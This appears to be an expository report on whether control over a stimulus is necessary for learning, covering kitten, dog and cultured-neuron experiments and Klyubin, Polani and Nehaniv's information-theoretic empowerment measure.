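# Controllability as a condition for learning from inputs, and Klyubin's definition of control

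## An agent, its sensors and its power over what it senses

An agent controls an input when its actions can change what it later senses. Most people can silence their own alarm clock but not a car alarm across the street, though they hear both. Psychologists, roboticists and neuroscientists have each studied whether this difference matters for learning. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure an agent's control over its sensors in bits. A group in Tokyo came to the subject through experiments on living and simulated neurons, and in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* (2019), Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami made a simple form of control a condition for learning.

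### A robot and a wall

A robot drives along a line towards a wall. While it is near the wall, its distance sensors send electrical pulses into a network of neurons, some of which steer the robot. If enough of these steering neurons fire shortly after a pulse, the robot turns round and drives away, and the pulses stop. A second robot has the same kind of network and receives the same kind of pulses, but its pulses stop at random moments, whatever the steering neurons do.

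In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues ran both versions with a virtual robot and cultures of 47 to 110 rat cortical neurons. The robot turned only if more than five of ten chosen output neurons fired within a set time after the stimulus.

The first robot could learn to turn, because turning has an effect that gets back to its network. The second robot's network may receive just as many pulses, but it cannot learn to end them, because no way of steering ends them any sooner. It might still learn to predict them if, for example, a light always flashed a second before they began. The pulses might also change the network without teaching it anything useful.

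Both robots are agents in the sense Sinapayen and colleagues used in 2019, meaning a neural network in a body that can change its surroundings by acting. A sensor carries part of the world's state to the network, and an actuator, such as a wheel, carries the network's output back into the world. Together they form a perception-action loop, in which actions change the world, the world changes the sensors, and the sensors influence the next action. Klyubin and colleagues describe the loop in discrete time steps. At each step, the sensor reading S depends on R, the state of everything else, including the wall and the robot's position and body. The action A depends on the reading. The next state of R depends on its current state and the action, and the next reading depends on that new state.

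The first robot's loop is closed because its output affects the stimulus it receives. The second robot's loop is open because the stimulus comes and goes whatever the robot does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as, at a minimum, something that past observations influence and that acts to influence future ones. For the pulses, the second robot meets only the first condition, since they can affect its steering but it cannot affect them. With a camera, it could meet both conditions, because turning would change the view. Control is a relation between an agent and a particular input, so the same agent can control one input but not another.

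Experimenters can open the loop in more than one way. In an earlier simulation, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017, *Learning by stimulation avoidance*) stimulated the open-loop network constantly, wherever the robot went. This takes away control but also changes how much stimulation the network gets, so a comparison with the closed loop mixes two differences. To separate them, the group ran a further test in which the open-loop robots received the same average amount of stimulation as the closed-loop ones.

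"Open loop" has another meaning in the literature on measuring control. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the 2005 measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call a sequence of actions open-loop when the agent fixes all of it in advance and checks its sensors only at the end. An agent that acts this way can still have plenty of control, like someone who crosses a familiar room in the dark to reach the light switch.

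"Controllability" also has two meanings. In control engineering, where the term goes back to Rudolf Kalman, a system is controllable if outside inputs can drive it to any state. In this report, the term means that an agent's own outputs can affect the source of something it senses.

### Control in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, provides a unit for measuring control. A sender puts a signal X into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. For the robot, X is the action, either turn or go on, and Y is the sensor reading a moment later, either pulses or quiet. The channel is everything between the action and the reading: the steering, the floor, the wall and the sensor. A table of conditional probabilities, p(y|x), describes the channel by giving the chance of each reading after each action.

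Uncertainty comes in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of it and a foregone conclusion has none. In general the uncertainty about Y, its entropy, is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one signal reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains for someone who already knows the action.

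Suppose that turning always brings quiet and going on always brings pulses. If the robot turns half the time, H(Y) is one bit, and because the action fully determines the reading, the mutual information is also one bit. If the robot turns only one time in ten, the readings vary less and the mutual information drops to 0.47 bits. If it never turns, the mutual information is zero, even though the robot is as able to stop the pulses as before.

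Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could give:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For the robot just described, C is one bit no matter how rarely the robot turns. In Murray's (2010) lecture slides, *Communication channels and Information*, the channel is fixed and the sender can choose only what to send through it.

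Noise lowers the capacity. If the reading is reversed one time in ten, a turn sometimes fails to stop the pulses and they sometimes stop without one, so the capacity falls to 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If the reading is reversed half the time, the action makes no difference to it and the capacity is zero. But if it is reversed every time, the capacity is back to one bit, because turning now always starts the pulses. By this measure, that is as much control as always stopping them, since capacity doesn't depend on whether the effect is welcome.

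Extra actions do not necessarily give an agent more control over what it senses. Murray gives the example of a channel with three inputs, two of which always produce different outcomes, while the third produces either outcome at random. Using all three equally often yields two-thirds of a bit. Dropping the random one yields a full bit, which is the channel's capacity. A robot therefore gains no control from an additional manoeuvre that stops the pulses half the time.

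The open-loop robot's capacity is zero. The pulses are as likely to stop after a turn as after no turn, so the two rows of the table are identical and no mixture of actions transmits any information. Klyubin and colleagues measured control by this capacity, treating the agent's actions as the sent signal and its later sensor readings as the received signal. They named the measure empowerment.

Another reason mutual information would have been a poor choice is that it has no direction. Because I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), an observer learns as much about the action from the reading as about the reading from the action, and cannot tell from the number which produced which.

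The open-loop robot shows the trouble this can cause. Suppose it has a reflex to turn whenever it senses pulses, and that pulses and quiet each persist from one moment to the next nine times in ten. A log of its turns and the readings that followed would show a strong relation of 0.53 bits, because a turn means that the pulses were on, and they probably still are. The noisy closed-loop robot has the same score when it turns half the time, but its turns do stop the pulses nine times in ten. The score from the log alone therefore can't distinguish the robot that has control from the one that has none.

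Capacity distinguishes them, provided that the table p(y|x) comes from intervention. Salge and colleagues explain that this means setting X deliberately, observing Y, and ruling out both a common cause and any influence of Y on X. If a coin toss determines how the reflex robot turns, the relation disappears. Klyubin and colleagues call mutual information acausal and capacity causal, because capacity requires complete control over X. Capacity has a direction because the maximisation varies the actions while keeping the world's response to them fixed. Swapping X and Y would describe a different channel, from the robot's readings to its actions.

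### Spikes and connections

To explain how a network could come to use the control it has, we also need some background on neurons. A neuron is a cell that collects electrical input from other neurons and, when the input gets high enough, sends a brief pulse, or spike, to further neurons. The weight of a connection is how strongly a spike pushes the receiving neuron towards firing. In the 2017 simulation by Sinapayen and colleagues, the weight is a number that the program adds to the receiving neuron's input whenever the sending neuron spikes. Some neurons have negative weights, so their spikes make other neurons less likely to fire. The weights largely determine how a network responds to a stimulus, so a lasting change in its responses usually means that its weights have changed.

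Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, is one rule for changing the weights of connections between neurons. A connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, within about 20 milliseconds in the 2017 model, and weaker if it fires just after. Biologists have found STDP in species from insects to humans. The rule works a bit like a crude guess about cause, since a spike may have helped to cause one that came just after it, but not one that came before it.

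The rule is local, meaning it depends only on the timing of spikes at the two ends of a connection. The 2017 model also has no separate reward signal to mark an action as a success. Turning away from a wall can therefore strengthen the connections that produced the turn only if the end of the pulses changes the timing of spikes.

### Three things that go by the name of learning

Researchers use "learning" to mean several things, each of which the open-loop robot may or may not be able to do. One is acquiring an action, which means coming to produce a particular output reliably after a particular input. Masumori and colleagues track this through the reaction time, measured from the start of the stimulation to the moment the robot avoids the wall, which gets shorter as a network learns. It is better not to require that the output stop the pulses, because the open-loop robot would then fail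 by definition and nobody would need to run the experiment. Whether a network will settle on a response when no response affects the pulses is an open question.

An agent can also acquire a prediction, which Sinapayen and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, define as information that arises inside an agent and matches the content of an external input, but comes before it. The definition does not mention action. Astronomers predict eclipses though they cannot control the moon, and a robot that cannot stop its pulses might still learn to anticipate them from a reliable sign, such as a flash of light. If the pulses started at random and without warning, the robot could not predict them, even if it could stop them at will.

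In its broadest sense, learning is any lasting change that input causes. Such changes are hard to avoid under STDP, and *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* concludes that any stimulation can strengthen or weaken connections. Masumori and colleagues saw such a change in their open-loop cultures. The stimulus set off fewer spikes in the rest of the network at the end of the experiment than at the start, although the cultures had acquired no action that could stop it. Whether to call this change learning is partly a matter of taste, but if it counts, the claim that learning requires control is false.

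Sinapayen and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a network can learn to react to an input only if some subset of its outputs can modify the source of that input. They call this condition Controllability and present it as a special case of Klyubin's definition of control. The experiments they cite for it concern acquiring an action, but they conclude more broadly that Controllability is "necessary for proper learning" in both biological and simulated networks.

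## Early experiments on subjects that could or could not stop a stimulus (1963–2002)

Psychologists were giving pairs of kittens or dogs the same stimulation, but letting only one animal in each pair control it, more than fifty years before anyone named Controllability as a condition for learning. Around 2000, two researchers in Haifa applied the idea to neurons in a dish.

### One kitten walks, the other rides

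Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known of these experiments in 1963. Held's earlier work had suggested that adults adapt fully to distorted vision only if they see the results of their own movements. Held and Hein wanted to know whether the same is true of an animal first learning to use its eyes. The rival view was that such an animal mainly has to connect sensations with one another, which it could do while sitting still.

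The experiment used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in the dark until one kitten was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks. The two kittens then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. The active kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar. The passive kitten rode at the other end in a small gondola that kept its feet off the floor. Chains and gears copied the active kitten's steps and turns to the gondola. Both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the active kitten caused that movement.

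Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. They lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table, where a normal kitten stretches out its forepaws before it touches anything. They put it on a board across a sheet of glass, with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. They also checked whether it blinked at an approaching object. The active kittens passed all three tests, and on the glass they stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The passive kittens did not put out their paws or blink, and they stepped down on the deep side about as often as on the shallow one.

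The passive kittens' pupils responded to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they passed the tests after two days of running free in a lit room, so the ride had not simply damaged their eyes or legs. Before those two days, they had plenty of practice at seeing, and at walking in the dark between sessions, but no chance to do both at once.

Held and Hein concluded that sight comes to guide movement only if the animal's own movements change what it sees. One objection is that every test required a movement. A kitten that saw the drop but had never connected it with its own steps would fail just as a kitten that could not see depth would. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning to act than about learning to perceive. Hein and Diamond later found that kittens cannot develop visually guided reaching until they have visually guided walking, which also suggests that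 they learn separate skills rather than a single ability to see.

Another objection is that the passive kittens may have been bored since, unlike the walking kittens, they had no need to look where they were going. Richard Walk and colleagues later kept kittens still but gave them something lively to watch, and these kittens also came to avoid the deep side. Hein, Held and a colleague had meanwhile reported an experiment in which each kitten served as its own partner, with one eye open while it walked and the other while it rode. Only the eye that had been open during walking could guide the kitten's movements afterwards. A difference in liveliness between kittens cannot explain this result, though a kitten might still pay less attention during its rides. Walk's result is stronger evidence against a strict reading of the 1963 experiment, because it means at least one of the three skills can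 develop without control.

The two kittens were not exactly matched either. The passive kitten could turn its head, so it had some control over its view.

### Dogs that could not stop a shock

The kittens could change their view by walking, but they could not switch it off. Experiments on dogs that began in Philadelphia in the mid-1960s studied a narrower kind of control, the ability to end a stimulus. Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman put dogs in a harness and gave them a series of electric shocks that they could not escape. A day later they put each dog in a shuttle box, a cage with a low barrier across the middle, where the dog could end or avoid a shock by jumping the barrier. Most untrained dogs soon learn to jump, but many of the dogs that had been shocked in the harness sat still and took the shocks.

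This could have come from the shocks themselves or from the dogs' inability to stop them. To find out which, Seligman and Steven Maier ran an experiment in 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received 64 shocks in the harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. The yoked group received the same number of shocks, but pressing the panel didn't end them, and the experimenters set the length of the shocks to match the escape group's average. The third group received no shocks in the harness. All the dogs then had ten trials in the shuttle box.

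Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials, compared with one dog in the unshocked group and none in the escape group. On average, the yoked dogs failed on 7.25 trials, the escape group on 2.63, and the unshocked group on 2.25. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance assignment. If six of the sixteen shocked dogs would have failed regardless of their group, random assignment would put all six in the yoked group only about once in 286 tries.

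Yoking allows a conclusion about control because the escape and yoked groups received about the same amount of shock. The amount therefore cannot explain why only the yoked group failed. Comparison with the third group shows that shock did almost no harm when the subjects could control it.

The psychologist Russell Church had pointed out a weakness in this method in 1964. Even if control makes no difference, the yoked group may do worse on average when some dogs are more sensitive to shock than others, although both groups receive the same total. A sensitive dog in the escape group presses the panel quickly and gets short shocks, while one in the yoked group gets shocks of the scheduled length, which will often be longer than it would have chosen. Only large differences between dogs could produce a gap of six to none this way, but matching the total doesn't by itself guarantee a fair comparison.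 Control also brings some predictability, because a dog that ends the shock by pressing a panel knows when the end is coming.

Overmier and Seligman had paralysed some of their dogs with curare during the first shocks, so that they could not move in any way that might become a habit. These dogs too later failed to escape. This also counted against a simpler explanation, that a dog might have picked up a habit of freezing because it happened to freeze just as an inescapable shock ended.

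Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and that they carried this expectation into the shuttle box. This is the theory of learned helplessness. Later versions defined a shock as uncontrollable if it is just as likely to end when the animal makes a response as when it does not.

### Passivity as the starting point

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reviewed fifty years of this research and concluded that their original theory was backwards. They now argued that passivity is an unlearned reaction to a long series of painful events, rather than something an animal learns from a lack of control, and that the brain detects and learns the presence of control.

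The evidence came mostly from rats, which received shocks to the tail and in some cases could end them by turning a wheel. Long shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin, and its activity suppresses escape. If the rat can stop the shocks, part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits this nucleus. To test this account, Maier's group silenced that prefrontal region with a drug during escapable shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but they later behaved as if they had never had control. When the group activated the region during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

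The yoked and escape dogs still differed, but on the revised account this was because prolonged shock impaired later learning and control prevented the impairment. The original explanation was that lack of control itself impaired learning, by teaching the dogs a false lesson. If the revised account is right, an uncontrollable stimulus should impair later learning only if it is also unpleasant and prolonged. A light that flashes whatever the animal does should have no such effect.

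The revision also distinguishes using control from being protected by it, which the original theory did not. The rats with the silenced prefrontal region learned an action that worked, but they did not get the protection. All three groups of dogs had full control in the shuttle box, yet the yoked dogs failed to learn there, although their jumps would have ended the shock. Control over a stimulus is therefore not always enough for learning to stop it. The helplessness experiments provide little evidence about whether control is necessary, because in the harness the yoked dogs were in the same position as the open-loop robot.

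### Neurons that could switch off their stimulus

In 2001, Guy Shahaf and Shimon Marom published the first well-known experiment on control over a stimulus in a dish of cortical neurons. Such a dish has no dorsal raphe nucleus and presumably feels no pain, so any effect of control would have to come from the network itself.

Shahaf and Marom took neurons from the cortex of newborn rats and grew them for about three weeks over an array of about sixty electrodes, which could record spikes and deliver pulses. By then the cells had connected themselves into a network without any plan. Shahaf and Marom sent a pulse into one place in the network every one to three seconds and watched another electrode for a spike 40 to 60 milliseconds later. The delay matters because a pulse can also set off nearby cells directly. In *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks* (2013),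 Pimashkin, Gladkov and colleagues point out that if drugs block the connections between neurons, the only spikes left are those within 10 milliseconds of the pulse. A spike after 40 milliseconds has therefore come through the network.

At first, the chosen electrode responded to about one pulse in ten. The pulses continued until it had responded to two of the last ten, or until ten minutes had passed. They then stopped for five minutes before the next cycle. The network had no other task, and its only reward was the pause. Shahaf and Marom counted the pulses needed in each cycle, and the number fell over about ten cycles.

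Reaching the target once is very weak evidence of learning. If every pulse has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing the response, two responses within ten pulses occur after about 26 pulses on average, without any learning. If the chance rises to one in five, the average drops to about 11. The evidence for learning is therefore the slope of the curve over many cycles, though a single curve can easily slope downwards for a while by luck.

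According to Sinapayen and colleagues, all the networks succeeded in the simple version of the task. Shahaf and Marom also set a selective version, in which the response had to grow at one electrode without growing at a second, and only about half the networks learned it. The selective version matters because a network that merely became more excitable would pass the simple one by responding more at every electrode, including the chosen one.

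Shahaf and Marom also needed to show that stopping the pulses contributed to the result. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, note that without the feedback from response to stimulus, Shahaf and Marom's procedure gave no declining curve. The networks without feedback resemble the dogs whose panel did nothing, but it remains unclear whether they received the same number of pulses at the same times as those with feedback, as properly yoked networks would.

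### The stimulus regulation principle

Shahaf and Marom explained their result with what they called the stimulus regulation principle, an idea that goes back to the behaviourists Clark Hull and Edwin Guthrie. According to this principle, the stimulus drives the animal, or the network, to change, and a successful response removes the stimulus, which ends the change. Learning therefore does not require the separate brain system that many theories of learning include, which delivers a reward to reinforce whatever the animal has just done.

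For a network of neurons, the principle has two parts, which Shahaf and Marom call "modifiability" and "stability". Modifiability means that stimulation changes the network's connections, moving it through one arrangement after another. Stability means that the connections stay as they are without stimulation. Removing the stimulus therefore leaves the network in the arrangement that happened to produce the response, without strengthening any connections.

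A single-celled pond animal called *Stentor* behaves in much this way. In *Operant Behavior*, Staddon retells the biologist H. S. Jennings's account of how it responds when irritating particles drift into its mouth. It first bends aside. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the current of water, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. It keeps changing its behaviour until the irritation ends. But a *Stentor* that meets the same particles a day later will almost certainly start again from the beginning, whereas a cat that has found its way out of a box escapes faster the next time. Learning therefore requires both searching until a stimulus stops and retaining the solution for the next encounter. In the stimulus regulation principle, stability accounts for this retention.

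Sinapayen and colleagues found this explanation unconvincing. They asked why the network needs several cycles to learn if it keeps its arrangement once the pulses stop, and why the pulses do not disrupt the good arrangement when they start again. They attributed the learning to the timing of spikes, through STDP, rather than to the amount of stimulation.

In theory, both questions can be answered using the principle. A network might have a good arrangement, which needs 10 pulses to reach the target, and a bad one, which needs 100. If each pulse has a 1 in 200 chance of flipping the network from either arrangement to the other, the bad arrangement has a 39% chance of changing during a cycle, but the good one has only a 5% chance because it ends the pulses sooner. After enough cycles, the network will be in the good arrangement about nine times in ten. The pulses do sometimes scramble the good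 arrangement, and several cycles are needed because each one gives only a chance of a lucky change. If the pulses lasted equally long whatever the network did, both arrangements would be equally likely to change, and the network would spend half its time in each.

So control could matter even if nothing strengthened successful connections. The falling curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism, since both a blind search and a directed rule can produce it. But a blind search should relapse occasionally, at random times, while a network in which success strengthens the right connections should mostly keep improving.

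### Attempts to repeat the result

Other groups had trouble getting the effect. The most careful attempts to repeat the original procedure came from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. *The Effect of Learning on Bursting* (Stegenga, Le Feber and colleagues, 2009) reports 12 experiments on nine cultures of rat cortex. On average, the number of pulses needed fell by about three-quarters of a pulse per cycle, but the individual curves were erratic. Typically a culture improved quickly, got worse again starting between the tenth and twentieth cycles, and then settled at a low number. In the paper's examples, the response at the chosen electrode temporarily fell back to its level before training, while the response of the network as a whole stayed the same.

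Le Feber and colleagues, from the same laboratory, attempted 16 experiments and completed ten. In three cultures they found no electrode with a suitable response, and in three more the network's reaction to the pulses faded too quickly. Of the ten completed experiments, five produced clear learning curves, with the pattern of improvement, relapse and recovery. Three needed few pulses from the start, which left no improvement to measure, and two fluctuated wildly with no trend.

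The relapse came around cycle 20, give or take six, and Shahaf and Marom had published only the first ten to twelve cycles. Le Feber and colleagues noticed a similar bump near cycle 18 in a later average of 16 experiments by Marom's group, who had not remarked on it. A blind search would produce relapses, but there is no obvious reason for them to cluster around the same cycle. Le Feber and colleagues suggest that a network settles into a balance between its activity and its connections. In their account, training can temporarily push one connection out of this balance, and the rest of the network then reorganises and may or may not keep the new response. This is a guess, but it fits another of their findings. Although the task concerned a single pathway, about 65% of the lasting connections they could measure between electrodes had changed in strength after training, some up and some down.

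Le Feber and colleagues also tested whether the closed loop changes a network more than stimulation alone. For each experiment they multiplied the share of connections that had changed by the average size of the change. The result was 0.43 after training, 0.20 after a similar period of pulses at randomly chosen electrodes, and 0.10 after a similar period without pulses. The difference between training and random pulses was statistically significant, and they conclude that the extra change must come from the feedback. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because there were only four experiments with random pulses, and these differed from training in the location and schedule of the pulses as well as in the lack of control. Shorter tests had found little difference between stimulating one electrode and many, which makes the location less of a concern but not the schedule. A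 yoked culture, which receives a recording of another culture's pulses, would have removed both differences.

Pimashkin and colleagues used neurons from the hippocampus of mice and replaced the fixed target of two responses in ten with one set for each electrode. They first measured the electrode's responses to pulses the culture could not stop, and then required a response as strong as the best 15% of those. Six of nine experiments at this setting succeeded, but none did with targets based on the best 5%, 10% or 20%, for a total of six out of 24. The result calls for caution because only one of four settings worked, and because they define success as a fall to half the original time in one place and to 0.6 of it in another. When they retested the six successful cultures four to six hours later, three had kept the improvement.

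Their cultures also did not learn selectively. Responses grew across the whole network, and no more at the trained electrode than elsewhere. Shahaf and Marom had designed their harder task to exclude this result, and without such selectivity, these cultures may simply have become more excitable in general. However, responses did not speed up when the same cultures received pulses they could not stop. Those pulses came in fixed ten-minute blocks and always before the training, so the two conditions again differed in more than control. Stegenga and colleagues had found better evidence of a local effect. During training, the firing pattern at the chosen electrodes changed more than twice as fast as the patterns elsewhere.

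A more basic doubt is whether external pulses can produce lasting changes in such cultures at all. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, ran 112 experiments on 18 cultures, using procedures close to several that others had reported as successful. They measured how much each culture's activity changed from the hour before strong stimulation to the hour after, and compared this with the change between the two hours before stimulation. In most of the procedures, activity did change after stimulation, but it had usually changed just as much without it.

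Only one procedure gave an effect larger than this drift. It paired pulses at two electrodes, one a few milliseconds before the other. Afterwards the network responded more to the leading electrode and less to the following one, as STDP would predict. The original article attributed the effect to calming the network's spontaneous bursts with extra electrical pulses. In *Correction*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) reported that they had mixed up two sets of data and that the successful cultures had received extra magnesium, which also suppresses bursts. They withdrew the paragraph arguing that electrical calming was the key to plasticity.

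Wagenaar and colleagues did not try Shahaf and Marom's closed loop, so their failures do not contradict its results. If anything, the failures are to be expected if control matters, since none of their cultures could stop the pulses. But they also show how easily drift can be mistaken for learning. A downward curve in a single culture proves little unless the experimenters know how much that culture would have drifted on its own.

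Opinions have stayed divided. Eytan, who had worked with Marom, wrote in *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* (2011) that several groups had replicated the result, but that nobody had yet taught one network two different responses at the same time. Eytan suspected that the cells are too densely connected for one pathway to change without disturbing the others. A 2015 review, *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity*, said it was still controversial whether cultures can learn, and VanDongen (2020) called the studies inconclusive. Given the averages from Twente, the effect is probably real in some cultures. But it is fragile, and the experiments that repeated it did not hold the pulses constant while taking away control, which Seligman and Maier had tried to do with their dogs in 1967.

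## Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measure control as channel capacity (2004–2008)

Held, Seligman, Marom and their colleagues either gave a subject control over a stimulus or withheld it. They had no scale for partial control, such as the passive kitten's freedom to turn its head. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed such a scale in 2005. They wanted a single quantity that could guide the behaviour of any animal or robot, and they built it from earlier work on regulation, perception and engineering. They did not draw on the control experiments, and *Empowerment* cites none of them.

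### Ideas from Ashby, Gibson, and Touchette and Lloyd

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already described regulation in terms of information in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines a buyer who tests two heated water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record reveals less about the disturbances. A good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbance to whatever it protects.

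Ashby found a limit to this with a game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator who always gave the same response would get a different outcome for each disturbance. With nine rows and three columns, each outcome can cover at most three rows, so the regulator cannot keep the number of different outcomes below three. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, and concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

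Ashby also argued that if a perfect regulator can hold the outcome at any target, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome. Information passes in full from that person to the outcome, and none passes from the disturbance. Klyubin and colleagues later measured control in a similar way, except that their agent both sends and receives the information.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv followed the psychologist James Gibson in describing the world from the agent's side. Gibson's *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) describes an animal's surroundings by what they offer, or "afford", the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy animal. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. A physicist could measure the cube without knowing anything about hands, but whether someone can grasp it depends on both the cube and the hand.

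Klyubin and colleagues went further than Gibson by defining what an agent does entirely by what it perceives. Gibson considered affordances real and allowed that there may be many that no animal has yet used, but an option adds to empowerment only if its result reaches the agent's sensors. Gibson also opposed using Shannon's theory for perception, arguing that the world does not send messages to an observer. Klyubin and colleagues replied that the theory works without any intention to communicate. This seems right, since a channel is only a table of probabilities, which can describe a wall and a distance sensor as well as it describes a telegraph.

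The closest model for Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition came from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who treated a controller as a channel. In their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a system starts in state X, the controller takes a setting C, and the system ends in state X′. For a known starting state x, they measure the degree of control by I(X′;C|x), which is how much an observer learns about the final state from the controller's setting.

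Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. If both states are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and a controller that acts without observing the state leaves that uncertainty unchanged. A controller that observes the state first can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. It gains one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If its observation is wrong one time in ten, both amounts fall to 0.53 bits.

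Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), had proved that no controller can do better than this exchange rate:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty a controller removes using feedback, and ΔH(open) is the most any controller could remove without observing the state. The last term is the information the controller gains by observing it. In their 2004 proof, the observation leaves the controller with a narrower range of starting states, whose uncertainty is H(X|C) on average. The controller then applies an action to that range, and no action can remove more than ΔH(open). The total reduction is therefore at most I(X;C) + ΔH(open), where I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

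The bound limits how much feedback can add for a controller whose responses are already in place. It doesn't cover how a controller could acquire the right responses, which was the problem for the cultures in Haifa.

### Building the definition

Touchette and Lloyd modelled one step, but a robot may have to make several moves before anything it senses changes. Klyubin and colleagues therefore needed a model of many steps. In two papers from 2004, they had traced how information flows through perception-action loops, and they kept the same three variables: the sensor S, the action A, and everything else, R.

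They unroll the loop in time by giving each variable a separate copy for each step:

R_t → S_t → A_t → R_{t+1} → S_{t+1} → …

Each arrow means that the first variable influences the second. Another arrow runs from R_t to R_{t+1}. The unrolled loop has no cycles, because an action can influence only later states of the world and later readings.

Klyubin and colleagues then cut the arrows from the sensor to the action. This gives the agent what they call "free will", meaning that it can choose any sequence of actions regardless of what it senses, so the measure doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. In 2008 they compared cutting the arrows to removing a robot's controller and studying the empty shell.

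Finally, they pick a number of steps, n. The agent performs n actions, and its sensor takes a reading after the last one. The sequence of actions is the sent signal and the reading is the received one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), define n-step empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A_t, A_{t+1}, …, A_{t+n−1}; S_{t+n})

where a stands for a whole sequence of n actions. The agent's body and surroundings determine the probabilities p(s|a) of each reading after each sequence.

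Because the agent chooses whole sequences of actions, its empowerment can be higher than if it chose each action independently. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to move one cell left or right at each step. After two steps it is two cells to the left, two cells to the right, or back where it started. Its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which it reaches by making these three results equally likely. To do this, it chooses left-left a third of the time, right-right a third of the time, and otherwise one move each way. If it chose each move independently, it would do best by choosing left or right with equal probability. It would then end up back at the start half the time, and the information would be only 1.5 bits.

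The measure uses a single sensor reading, taken at the end of the n steps, so it excludes any effect that takes longer to reach the sensors. Klyubin and colleagues point out that it could instead use the whole series of readings or the agent's memory, but they use the single reading for simplicity.

### When empowerment is zero

Empowerment is zero exactly when every sequence of actions gives the same distribution of sensor readings.

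To prove one direction, suppose the distribution of readings is the same for every sequence. Then knowing which sequence the agent chose does not change the odds of any reading, so H(S|A) equals H(S). The mutual information is therefore zero however the agent chooses, and so is its maximum.

Conversely, suppose that two sequences, a and b, give different distributions. Let the agent choose only between these two, by tossing a fair coin. The overall chance of a reading s is then halfway between p(s|a) and p(s|b). These two chances differ for at least one reading, so its overall chance equals neither, and the reading depends on the choice. As Touchette and Lloyd note, mutual information is zero only if two variables are independent, so here it is positive. The capacity is the maximum mutual information, so it is positive too.

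Even slight control gives an agent more than zero empowerment. If a lamp lights up 50% of the time after one action and 51% of the time after another, the agent has some control over it, though less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But an agent's readings can change constantly when it has no control over them. The open-loop robot's pulses came and went, but its empowerment was zero.

### Which kinds of power count

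An agent's control over something counts toward its empowerment only if the agent can sense the result. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. From the surgeon's point of view you control that neuron, but if you never perceive the result, even indirectly, you can't know that you control it, and your empowerment is no greater. In another example, someone turns the page of a book with either the left or the right hand. These count as the same result if the reader senses only the page, but as different results if the reader also feels which hand is moving.

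Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. Someone with money in the bank has more options than someone without, whether or not they spend it. Klyubin and colleagues give this example, along with a chimpanzee's status, which affects its choice of mates, and "mobility" in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. Salge and colleagues add that the agent need not actually choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum. That choice is used only to calculate the channel's capacity.

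Counting the available actions doesn't measure control either, because different actions may have the same result. An agent that perceives the same result after each of a hundred actions has no control, while one that can reliably bring about two states it can tell apart has one bit of control. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that an agent can treat all action sequences with the same effect as a single "meta-action", so the hundred actions would count as one.

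### A grid, a box and a maze

Empowerment is easiest to calculate when each sequence of actions has only one possible result. Then H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(S), the uncertainty about the reading. H(S) is largest when all the readings the agent can bring about are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those readings.

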